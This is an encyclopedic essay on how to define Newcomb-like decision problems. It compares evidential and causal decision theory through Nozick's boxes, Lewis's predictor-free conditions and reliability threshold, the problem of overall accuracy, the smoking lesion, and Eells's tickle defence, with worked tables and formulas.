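# What Counts as a Newcomb-Like Decision Problem: Definitions, Thresholds and Measures

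## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act (1969)

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which an agent's choice is evidence about a fact that the choice cannot affect. In the standard example, a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the agent will do. Choosing one way suggests that the box is full, but nothing the agent does now can fill it. Decision theorists have used such problems for more than half a century to test rival accounts of rational choice. They still disagree about the right answer and about which problems belong to the class.

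Newcomb-like problems are named after William Newcomb, a Californian physicist who devised the first example. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which is the starting point for the later literature.

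### The boxes and the four outcomes

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), five years after the essay, Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who restated the problem. A being has often predicted people's choices, including the agent's own, and the agent has enormous confidence in its ability. The agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The being puts the $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both or let a random event decide. The agent knows all these rules. The being makes its prediction and fills the second box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses.

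In the 1969 version, both boxes are opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent to make the case easier to explain, and they note that this does not change its structure. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

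The rows are *acts*, the agent's options. The columns are *states*, the possible conditions of the rest of the world that affect the outcome. The agent chooses an act without knowing which state holds.

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. One act *dominates* another if it gives a better outcome in every state, so taking both boxes dominates taking one. This is the first of Nozick's two arguments. The second is that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, and an agent who takes only the second will almost certainly leave with the million. This argument relies on *conditional probability*, the probability of a state given that the agent does a certain act. The probability that the second box is full is high given that the agent takes it alone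 and low given that the agent takes both.

The dominance argument assumes that the contents of the box are *causally independent* of the act, meaning that nothing the agent does now affects them. One of Gardner's readers, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, doubted this and suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opened it, as on some readings of quantum mechanics. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that a bystander has been staring into it for a week. The agent's problem seems no different, and the bystander knows what is in the box. Several readers said they would choose differently if the predictor were still at work when they began deliberating, since their thinking could then affect the prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, avoids this by giving the agent ample time to deliberate after the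 predictor has filled the boxes.

### The evidential and the causal formula

Each argument corresponds to a general rule for valuing acts. The evidential rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In the older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, as Schmidtz and Wright explain, each column of a table had a single probability, whichever row the agent chose. Jeffrey added a second table, which gives the probability of each state separately for each act. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) multiplies the two tables together, entry by entry, and adds up along the row:

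V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the states, P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, and u(A, S) is the value of the outcome when the agent does A in state S. Suppose that value is proportional to money. Write R for the predictor's *conditional reliability*, the probability that the prediction is correct given the act chosen, and let it be the same for both acts. Nozick put no number on it. Schmidtz and Wright use 90 per cent, and so does Neal in his worked figures:

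V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a margin of $799,000.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT), which philosophers worked out in the decade or so after Nozick's essay, values an act by what it would bring about. It holds fixed the probabilities of states that the act cannot cause:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

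The only difference on the page is that P(S) has replaced P(S | A). Let q be the agent's probability that the second box is full, taken without supposing either act. Then:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever q is. An agent who is nearly sure that the box is full, with q at 0.9, expects $901,000 from taking both boxes and $900,000 from taking one. For an agent who is nearly sure that it is empty, with q at 0.1, the figures are $101,000 and $100,000. The calculation does not use the reliability R, although R may well have influenced the agent's estimate of q.

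The two camps agree about what to expect from each choice, but disagree about which probabilities should weight the outcomes. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them. Someone who takes both boxes because of that argument fully expects to leave with $1,000, and still thinks taking both is the better choice.

### Which states?

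So far the columns have recorded what the predictor foresaw. Nothing forces that choice. An analyst could equally well ask whether the predictor got it right, and Schmidtz and Wright set the resulting table beside the first:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The acts and the four sums of money are the same, but neither act dominates any longer. Taking one box pays $999,000 more than taking both if the predictor is correct and $1,001,000 less if the predictor is mistaken.

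The relations between act and state have changed too. In the first table, the states depend on the act probabilistically but not causally. In the second, the dependence is causal but not probabilistic. The predictor has a 90 per cent chance of being correct whichever act the agent chooses, so the act gives no information about which state obtains. But the act helps determine the state. If the million is already in the box, the agent makes the predictor correct by taking that box alone and mistaken by taking both.

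EDT values taking one box at $900,000 and taking two at $101,000 on either table. The causal formula would give the same values if applied to the second table with 0.9 and 0.1 as the fixed probabilities of the columns, and would therefore favor one box, whereas CDT recommends two. This application is mistaken because the formula is sound only for states the agent cannot causally affect, and the agent's choice can affect whether the prediction is "correct" or "mistaken". A definition that refers to acts being evidence about "the state", or to one act dominating another, is therefore incomplete until it specifies which states it means.

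Many of Gardner's readers thought that probability alone could determine the right table. They held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that otherwise one should calculate with conditional probabilities. Nozick had formulated this rule in the original essay but rejected it because of a case with no predictor.

In Nozick's example, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and any child of S is certain to have it. T did not carry the gene. A well-confirmed theory links the gene to a tendency toward scholarship. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father, so under the proposed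 rule he may not reason by dominance and should choose baseball. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is. He concluded that what matters for dominance is whether acts influence states, not whether they merely change our estimates of which state obtains.

Nozick was careful about how far this example carries over to the boxes. He warned that nobody can settle a hard case merely by producing an easy one that resembles it. Anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case is harder, without appealing to anything that could justify a different choice. Whatever verdict one reaches, the example is useful for defining Newcomb-like problems. The man's choice is evidence about something it cannot cause, so the essay that introduced the predictor also contained a case of the same general form without one.

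### How sure must the predictor be?

Nozick wrote of the puzzle in his 1969 essay that "it is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct" (quoted in Neal). He guessed that if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, everyone would take both boxes.

Nozick's remark is wrong if it means that the two theories agree at R = 0.6. EDT values one box at $600,000 and two boxes at $401,000, so it still recommends one, while CDT recommends two as always. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had calculated that the turning point was barely above one half, a threshold that the philosopher David Lewis later stated in general form. But Nozick was guessing about people, and presumed that at 0.6 nobody would feel drawn to the single box, whatever a formula gave. Neal, who like Nozick favours taking both, believes that many people would take one box. Neither offers a survey,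 and the readers' letters cannot settle the matter because the readers were responding to a problem with a nearly perfect predictor. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve that problem, 89 favoured taking the second box alone, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

Later practice has mostly gone against Nozick's requirement. Neal lists several philosophers who set the predictor's accuracy at 90 or 95 per cent, some of whom still call that highly accurate, and he finds no consensus on how low it may go. Newcomb reportedly did not insist on perfection. One consideration in Nozick's favour is that high reliability makes it easier for an agent to believe that the general figure applies to him. Neal points out that an agent facing a predictor who is right nine times in ten may suspect that he belongs to the tenth for whom the record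 means little. That suspicion is much harder to sustain against a predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000. This is a reason to prefer high reliability in a thought experiment, but hardly a reason to build it into the definition of the class.

### What a criterion has to do

A definition should let an analyst decide whether a new case is Newcomb-like. Resemblance to the boxes is a poor guide, as one of the letters to Gardner shows. A. S. Gilbert, of the National Research Council of Canada, considered Newcomb's problem effectively the same as a game in which the agent acts first and an observer tries to convey the choice to a "mindreader" in the next room, who then guesses it. The payoffs are the same in both games, and if the mindreader is supposed to be right 90 per cent of the time, so are the conditional probabilities. But in Gilbert's game the choice influences the guess and therefore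 the prize, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box. A criterion based only on payoffs and probabilities would put both games in the same class.

Sometimes the analyst does not know the causal facts that determine whether a decision has the form of Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright discuss the hypothesis, associated with the statistician R. A. Fisher, that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. The decision to smoke would have this form if the hypothesis were true and smoking itself did no harm, but not if smoking causes cancer. The correlation between smoking and cancer may look the same either way.

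Definitions of Newcomb-like problems fall into two families. A *structural definition* classifies a problem only by how its acts, states and payoffs are related. A *disagreement definition* counts a problem as Newcomb-like only if EDT and CDT recommend different acts in it.

The two can give different results for the same boxes. If the predictor is still 90 per cent accurate but the first box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000, EDT still values one box at $900,000 but now values two boxes at $1,000,000, so it joins CDT in recommending both. The choice is still good evidence about a sum it cannot affect, but the theories no longer conflict. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, considered such cases in a footnote and called them a "non-problem" that might nonetheless legitimately count as a version of Newcomb's, because they meet his conditions. Jeffrey, in the chapter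 *Decision*, described Newcomb problems as ones in which the agent regards the acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions that he would bring about or avert if he had the power, and that description does not depend on what any theory recommends. Neal, by contrast, reports that the philosophers José Luis Bermúdez and Arif Ahmed both treat a conflict between EDT and CDT as essential, and he frames his own conditions to ensure one. On their view, adding money to the first box can stop a case from being a Newcomb problem even if the predictor is just as accurate.

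## Lewis's definition, which needs no predictor and little reliability (1975–1981)

Lewis's 1979 paper is mainly about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both inform than if both keep quiet. Several philosophers, including Nozick, had noticed a resemblance to Newcomb's problem, but Lewis claimed that the two are the same problem. To show this, he had to decide which parts of Newcomb's story are essential, and he concluded that the predictor is not one of them.

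### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

Lewis retold the Prisoners' Dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Each prisoner faces a transparent box containing $1,000, and taking it counts as informing on the partner. A prisoner gets nothing for leaving the box, but the partner then receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box.

| | Partner leaves the thousand | Partner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
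| Agent leaves the thousand | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes the thousand | Agent $1,001,000, partner $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's own winnings are the four sums from Newcomb's problem. Leaving the thousand corresponds to taking only the second box, and taking the thousand corresponds to taking both. Lewis summed up each prisoner's decision in three conditions:

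- (1) The agent may take or leave a thousand dollars.
- (2) The agent may also receive a million, but nothing the agent does now has any effect on whether this happens.
- (3) The agent receives the million if and only if the partner leaves the partner's own thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares (1) and (2) but has a different third condition:

- (3′) The agent receives the million if and only if the predictor predicts that the agent leaves the thousand.

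Lewis set out to show that the difference between (3) and (3′) does not matter, starting with timing. In ordinary English, a "prediction" need not come in advance, since scientists credit a new theory with predicting phenomena they had already observed. Putting the million in the box beforehand makes it vivid that the choice cannot affect whether it is there, but condition (2) already guarantees this. The prediction could come during or even after the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it. Nozick had made the same observation, and Lewis knew of nobody who disputed it. Lewis added in a note, citing his own paper on time travel, that even a prediction made in advance may not be causally independent of the choice.

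Next he removed the prediction itself. A computer could examine the agent and send a pulse of current to a machine that dispenses the million, without anyone forming a belief about what the agent will do. Or people could fill the box according to the outcome of some process that they do not regard as a forecast at all. None of this changes the agent's decision. What survives is a weaker condition:

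- (3″) The agent receives the million if and only if a potentially predictive process, running before, during or after the choice, has an outcome that could justify predicting that the agent leaves the thousand.

The word "potentially" means that somebody could base a prediction on the outcome, whether or not anybody does. This is the most general version of the third condition, and from here Lewis worked back towards the prisoners through special cases of it. His favourite potentially predictive process was simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, places it in a replica of the agent's situation and watches what it does. That gives:

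- (3‴) The agent receives the million if and only if the agent's replica leaves its thousand.

For Lewis, a replica could be an atom-for-atom copy of the agent, but it could also be a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, as long as it corresponded to the agent in the right way. Some replicas track the agent's choices better than others, and even a poor one may have some predictive power. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. When the other prisoner takes the replica's place, (3‴) becomes (3), and the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

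By this point the problem no longer includes advance timing, a prediction or a predictor. The agent can still take or leave a small sure gain, and has no influence over a large prize. Whether the agent gets that prize depends on a fact that also bears on what the agent is likely to choose.

If Lewis is right, a person's opinions about Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma should match. Someone who would leave the thousand because the predictor is reliable reasons in the same way as someone who would keep quiet because their partner is like-minded. Lewis would take the thousand in both cases, even if he were certain that he and his partner would decide alike. To philosophers who refused to learn anything from "goofball cases" remote from ordinary life, he replied that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common". Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*,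 objects that the common ones are repeated games, but Lewis's argument concerns a single round.

The argument is most open to objection in its step from the replica to the partner. An atom-for-atom copy would plausibly decide as the agent does, but a stranger in the next cell might not. Lewis conceded that the partner is most likely neither an exact replica nor a very reliable guide to the agent's choice, so he also had to claim that a Newcomb problem requires very little reliability.

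### The threshold

Lewis measured reliability by the agent's degrees of belief, so the process's actual track record matters only by affecting those beliefs. Let *a* be the agent's probability that the process predicts correctly given that the agent takes the thousand, and *b* the same probability given that the agent leaves it. When the process is a partner's choice, a "correct prediction" means that the two prisoners decide alike. Lewis defined *average estimated reliability* as the average of *a* and *b*, (a + b)/2.

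He stated the threshold without showing the working, which is short. Let the million be worth 1 and the thousand be worth r, the *payoff ratio*, and suppose that the thousand is worth the same with or without the million. An agent who leaves the thousand gets the million if the process is correct:

V(leave) = b

An agent who takes the thousand has r for certain, and gets the million as well if the process is mistaken:

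V(take) = r + (1 − a)

EDT favours leaving the thousand if and only if b is greater than r + 1 − a. Rearranging gives:

a + b − 1 > r

Adding 1 to each side, subtracting nothing else, and halving the result gives Lewis's version:

(a + b)/2 > (1 + r)/2

In the standard problem r is 0.001, so average estimated reliability must exceed 0.5005. If a and b are both 0.5005, each act has an expected payoff of $500,500 and EDT is indifferent. If both are 0.51, EDT favours leaving the thousand, which has an expected payoff of $510,000, compared with $491,000 for taking it. CDT always recommends taking the thousand, so the two theories conflict whenever the average is above the threshold.

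The probability of the million is b if the agent leaves the thousand and 1 − a if the agent takes it. The first minus the second is a + b − 1, the *probability difference*. EDT therefore recommends leaving the thousand only when this difference is larger than r.

| Payoff ratio r | Small prize beside $1,000,000 | Average reliability must exceed | Probability difference must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
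| 0.001 | $1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The low threshold in Newcomb's problem thus results from the payoffs. Lewis noted that r may be somewhat above 0.001 for an agent who values each extra dollar less than the last. If such an agent valued the thousand at a hundredth of the million, the threshold would be 0.505, which is still low. But with $900,000 in the first box, the threshold would be 0.95, and a predictor with a conditional reliability of 0.9 would not meet it.

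Since only the sum of a and b matters, the process can be wrong about most choosers of one kind. For example, a predictor might always recognise people who will take both boxes, but recognise only one in a hundred of those who will take one. Then a is 1 and b is 0.01, and the average is 0.505. Someone who takes one box has a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing, but EDT still recommends taking one box in the standard problem, because a one per cent chance of the million has an expected value of $10,000 and taking both boxes yields only $1,000.

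### Why overall accuracy is the wrong quantity

Saying that a predictor is "right 95 per cent of the time" gives the share of all predictions that are correct, which is neither of the probabilities that Lewis averaged. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already noticed this difficulty in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted 1978). According to Neal, Levi took the requirement of a highly accurate predictor to be about this overall share. If far more people choose one way than the other, the share can be close to 1 while one of the conditional reliabilities is low. EDT uses the conditional reliabilities, so Levi concluded that the problem as he read it has no determinate solution.

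Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes, and 950 take both while 50 take only one. A lazy predictor says "two boxes" every time. A more discriminating one correctly predicts 930 of the 950 two-boxers and 20 of the 50 one-boxers. Both are right in 950 cases out of 1,000. The table shows what EDT recommends to an agent who uses these frequencies as probabilities for the present choice.

| | Always says "two boxes" | Discriminating predictor |
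|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Reliability given two boxes (a) | 1 | 0.979 |
| Reliability given one box (b) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average reliability | 0.5 | 0.689 |
| EDT value of one box | $0 | $400,000 |
| EDT value of two boxes | $1,000 | $22,053 |

The lazy predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, so its forecasts carry no information. The second box is always empty, the probability difference is zero, and EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. The discriminating predictor has the same overall accuracy but produces a sharp conflict between the theories. A definition that requires only high overall accuracy would therefore include a case with no dependence between act and state.

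Overall accuracy is also an average of a and b, but weighted by how many people take each option. It equals Lewis's figure when the population splits evenly, but can otherwise be far from it. If everyone so far has taken both boxes, a predictor who always predicts two boxes has a perfect record, but that record doesn't show how accurate the predictor would be for people who take one.

Neal replies to Levi that we should state the requirement in terms of the conditional reliabilities, which reflect the predictor's skill and not the popularity of each choice. That seems right. Levi's argument shows that a common description of the predictor is incomplete, but once the description includes a and b, it supplies all the probabilities that EDT requires.

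### Below the threshold

In a footnote, Lewis listed three ways the prisoners could fail to meet even his low standard. They may be too unlike each other, they may both be likely to choose at random, or the thousand may be worth too large a fraction of the million. He was still willing to count these "non-problems" as versions of Newcomb's problem, since conditions (1), (2) and (3″) hold.

Lewis offered two definitions. The structural definition consists of the three conditions. The disagreement definition adds that average estimated reliability must exceed (1 + r)/2, which makes the case, in his phrase, "fully problematic". For example, a case with $100,000 in the first box and a predictor with a conditional reliability of 0.6 satisfies both definitions. EDT values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $500,000. If the reliability falls to 0.52, the values are $520,000 and $580,000.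 The choice is still evidence about the contents of the second box, but that evidence is too weak to outweigh the sure gain, so the case satisfies only the structural definition.

The structural definition has a problem when reliability is exactly 0.5. If the partner's choice is wholly random from the agent's point of view, it can't justify any prediction about the agent, so condition (3″) seems to fail. Yet Lewis's footnote counts prisoners who are "apt to choose at random" among those who satisfy it. Perhaps he meant only that they choose at random some of the time. If he meant more, the definition would cover cases that are clearly not Newcomb problems. For example, it would cover a person who may take or leave $1,000 and also holds a free ticket in an unrelated lottery, since the draw settles a large prize that the person cannot influence. The definition is better read as requiring a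 probability difference above zero, however small. This also excludes a partner who tends to do the opposite of what the agent does. With such a partner, taking the thousand is evidence that the agent will get the million, as well as a gain in itself.

Lewis's threshold uses the agent's estimates, so the two prisoners may be in different positions. One may think they are very alike while the other sees no resemblance. If each estimate is above chance, both prisoners satisfy the structural conditions, but perhaps only one faces a conflict between EDT and CDT. The threshold also does not depend on why the prisoners are alike. The philosopher Lawrence Davis had considered partners who decide alike because both are rational, and Lewis remarked that they might equally be alike because both are prone to the same irrationalities.

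### Dependency hypotheses

In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis introduced Newcomb problems more generally, as a class of cases in which noncausal decision theory, his name for EDT, "gives the wrong answer". This is a disagreement definition that also assumes EDT is wrong. A defender of EDT could accept that the class exists but would say that CDT gives the wrong answer in those cases.

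The conditions of 1979 still required a process that could serve as a basis for prediction. In 1981 Lewis described the same structure with a small good that the agent may take or decline and a great evil that the agent cannot influence. Some earlier state of affairs, also beyond the agent's influence, makes the agent more likely both to take the good and to suffer the evil. Let g be the value of the good and e the cost of the evil. EDT recommends declining the good if and only if:

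P(evil | take) − P(evil | decline) > g/e

If the evil is missing the million, the left side is a + b − 1 and the right side is r, so the inequality is the same as the 1979 threshold. Lewis suggested that the difference on the left side could measure how much bad news taking the good would bring, though it is only one possible measure of dependence.

His larger innovation was to use *dependency hypotheses* as the states. A dependency hypothesis specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what the agent does now. Lewis's example was a cat named Bruce, whom he could brush, stroke or leave alone, and who might purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one hypothesis, each treatment produces a different response, so Lewis controls the purring. On another, Bruce does not purr whatever Lewis does. With three possible responses to each of three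 treatments, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses.

The agent's act cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true, because the hypothesis already includes all the influence that the act has. These hypotheses are therefore suitable states for CDT, and using them settles which columns belong in Newcomb's table. There are four hypotheses about the second box: it is full whatever the agent does, empty whatever the agent does, full only if the agent takes one box, or full only if the agent takes both. Condition (2) rules out the last two, leaving the columns of the original table. "The predictor is correct" is not a dependency hypothesis, since the agent's choice helps to make it true or false.

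Write C for the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief, and K for a dependency hypothesis. Let V(A and K) be the value the agent expects if the act is A and the hypothesis K is true. The two theories then become:

EDT: V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(A and K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K)

As *Egan and Agents* describes CDT, the agent divides credence among the hypotheses and does not revise it in light of the act. Lewis called this use of unconditional credences "essential", in a passage that Neal quotes. The two formulas can give different values only if C(K | A) differs from C(K) for some act A and hypothesis K, meaning that the act is evidence about how outcomes depend on acts.

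Suppose the predictor has a conditional reliability of 0.9. The agent's credence that the second box is full whatever the agent does is then 0.9 given that the agent takes one box and 0.1 given that the agent takes both. An agent who is equally likely to choose either way has an unconditional credence of 0.5, which differs from both figures. An agent who is 99 per cent sure of taking one box has an unconditional credence of 0.892. This is close to 0.9 but far from 0.1, so the condition must refer to *some* act and not only to the one the agent expects to choose.

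The condition also separates Newcomb's problem from Gilbert's game, in which the agent chooses first and a mindreader then tries to guess the choice. According to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, Lewis thought that each act the agent might do has determinate chances of outcomes, though not always a determinate outcome. A dependency hypothesis can therefore assign a 0.9 chance of the million to taking one box and a 0.1 chance to taking both. An agent in Gilbert's game who is certain of this hypothesis remains certain of it conditional on either act, so C(K | A) equals C(K) and the two theories agree.

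The 1981 condition can also hold when the agent may have some influence over the outcome. Suppose a person does not know whether daily walks would prevent an illness. On the first hypothesis, they will fall ill unless they walk, and on the second, they will fall ill regardless. The person gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, but believes that people who choose to walk are mostly those whom walking helps, so their credence in the first hypothesis is 0.8 given walking and 0.2 given not walking. Avoiding the illness has a utility of 100, and the trouble of walking has a utility of −60. The expected utility of walking is then 80 − 60 = 20 under EDT and 50 − 60 = −10 under CDT. Not walking has an expected utility of zero under both, since the person then falls ill on either hypothesis. The two theories therefore recommend different choices, even though condition (2) of the 1979 definition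 fails.

The theories can disagree in this way only if C(K | A) differs from C(K), but that difference is not enough, as the case with $900,000 in the first box shows. When an agent choosing between one box and two gives some credence to each act, the 1981 condition is equivalent to a + b − 1 ≠ 0. The theories recommend different acts only if a + b − 1 exceeds r.

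## When a correlation among people applies to the person choosing (1980s)

Lewis's threshold is low enough to admit many ordinary decisions, since many correlations in medical and social statistics are strong enough to meet it. But these statistics describe populations, while the probabilities in Lewis's inequality belong to one agent. In the 1980s, philosophers argued about when an agent should use a population statistic as a probability in her own decision.

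A person making a choice often should not apply a correlation among people to her own case. Suppose that tall people are more prone to back trouble and more likely to take up basketball, and that people of the same height run the same risk whether they play or not. Hearing that a stranger plays is then some evidence that the stranger will have a bad back. But a woman who knows her own height learns nothing more about her back by deciding to play, because her height *screens off* the decision from the back trouble. The correlation still holds among people in general, but it is absent from the probabilities she assigns to her own case.

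### The smoking lesion

The standard example uses the hypothesis, associated with Fisher, that a single gene causes both smoking and cancer. Tobacco companies promoted this explanation in the 1950s, and Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that they expected anyone who believed it to keep smoking. EDT, however, seems to imply that such a person should quit, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene, even if it did her no harm.

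Philosophers often replace the gene with a lesion. Suppose 20 per cent of people have the lesion. The urge to smoke occurs in 87.5 per cent of people with the lesion and 12.5 per cent of those without it. The smoking rate is 90 per cent among people with the urge and 10 per cent among those without it. Cancer develops in 50 per cent of people with the lesion and 5 per cent of those without it. In this example smoking does not cause cancer, so forcing everyone to smoke would not change the cancer rate. These invented rates give the following numbers for a population of 20,000.

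| | People | Cases of cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 4,950 | 1,665 | 0.336 |
| Urge, does not smoke | 550 | 185 | 0.336 |
| No urge, smokes | 1,450 | 95 | 0.066 |
| No urge, does not smoke | 13,050 | 855 | 0.066 |
| All smokers | 6,400 | 1,760 | 0.275 |
| All non-smokers | 13,600 | 1,040 | 0.076 |

An agent who knows only the totals for smokers and non-smokers will think that smoking goes with a much higher risk. In Schwarz's toy model, smoking adds 1 to the value of an outcome and cancer subtracts 10. With those values:

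V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.275 = −1.75

V(abstain) = −10 × 0.076 = −0.76

EDT recommends abstaining. The probability difference is about 0.2, twice the ratio of the good to the evil, so the case is above Lewis's threshold. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1 whether or not the agent has the lesion.

But people who are deciding whether to smoke usually know whether they want to. An agent who feels the urge belongs in one of the top two rows, and the rate there is 0.336 whatever she does:

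V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.336 = −2.36

V(abstain) = −10 × 0.336 = −3.36

EDT now recommends smoking too. Her urge raised her probability of having the lesion from 0.2 to about 0.64, and abstaining would not lower it. For someone without the urge, the probability is about 0.066 whether or not they smoke. Smokers have the lesion more often overall only because 77 per cent of them have the urge, compared with 4 per cent of non-smokers.

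### Eells's two kinds of belief

Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, built a general defence of EDT on this observation. His 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality* has a chapter on common causes and "symptomatic acts", which indicate a hidden cause. Eells distinguished an agent's beliefs about a random member of the population from her beliefs about herself. She may be sure that a randomly chosen smoker is more likely to have the lesion than a randomly chosen non-smoker. It does not follow that she is more likely to have it if she smokes, because she knows more about her own reasons than about a stranger's.

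Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*. The name comes from a thought experiment that Huttegger (2023) retells in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The agent in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger if the predictor has put the million in the box, and no tickle otherwise. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The urge to smoke plays a similar role in the lesion case. It leaves the agent unsure whether she has the lesion, but her act cannot make her any surer.

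Few hidden causes produce a sensation that reveals them to the agent, so Eells proposed a substitute, the *metatickle*, which is a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. He thought a sophisticated agent would always have one. As Huttegger quotes him, Eells assumed that a common cause makes a rational person perform a symptomatic act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself.

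Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument into formulas. Let C be the common cause, A the act and T the metatickle. If the cause can reach the act only through beliefs and desires, then it makes no difference to the act once those are fixed:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so for an agent who is certain of T, the act is no evidence about the cause:

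P(C | A) = P(C | not A)

If the act bears on the state S only by being evidence about the cause, it is no evidence about the state either:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

The lesion figures fit every step if T is the urge. Among people with the urge, 90 per cent of those with the lesion smoke, as do 90 per cent of those without it, and the risk of cancer depends only on the lesion.

The last formula requires the act and the state to be independent given the cause. Eells at first assumed this for common causes in general, under the name *conjunctive fork*. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption, and claimed that the defence rests on the nature of rational deliberation, not of causality. Jeffrey went further and left out common causes. He held that agents act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. An act may be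 evidence about the state when the agent starts deliberating, but by the time she finishes she has taken that evidence into account.

### Unnoticed urges and causes that act on deliberation

The obvious reply is that agents may not know their urges, since people misjudge their own motives. Eells spent part of his book trying to separate conscious from unconscious beliefs. Huttegger finds a further gap in the basic argument, which leaves out where the beliefs and desires in the metatickle come from. The agent could start with them, or she could acquire them while deliberating, in which case we need to know how.

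Fairly good self-knowledge can leave the conflict between the theories in place. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure she has the urge to smoke. Deciding to smoke would raise that figure to about 99 per cent, and deciding to abstain would lower it to 50 per cent. Her probability of cancer is then 0.33 if she smokes and 0.20 if she abstains. The difference of 0.13 is larger than 0.1, the ratio of the good of smoking to the evil of cancer, so EDT recommends abstaining. If she starts out 99 per cent sure, the difference shrinks to about 0.02 and EDT recommends smoking.

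This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to show that EDT always gives the same advice as CDT. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells himself as saying that a decision theory should ideally be usable by less sophisticated agents. The difficulty is much smaller for a definition of Newcomb-like problems, since it means only that the same lesion can create such a problem for one smoker and not for another, depending on what each knows.

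A more damaging reply is that the hidden cause may affect the deliberation itself. Eells had ruled this out by supposing, in a passage that Khan quotes, that the agent thinks the common cause too weak to interfere with her rationality, because her training and genetic make-up influence it far more. Suppose instead that the lesion also affects how people respond to the urge, so that 98 per cent of people with both the urge and the lesion smoke, but only 76 per cent of those with the urge but not the lesion. Overall, 90 per cent of people with the urge still smoke, so a survey that covered only urges and smoking would show no change. But for an agent who knows she has the urge, the probability of cancer is now 0.36 if she smokes and 0.11 if she abstains. The urge no longer screens off the act, and EDT again recommends abstaining.

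Sobel describes a case of this kind in which the agent has no sensation to notice. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to see consciously, if and only if there is some left. He considers himself highly suggestible and thinks he will change his mind and go to the lobby if and only if the signal moves him to. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going, while CDT recommends staying in his seat. Neither act dominates, since going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there is none.

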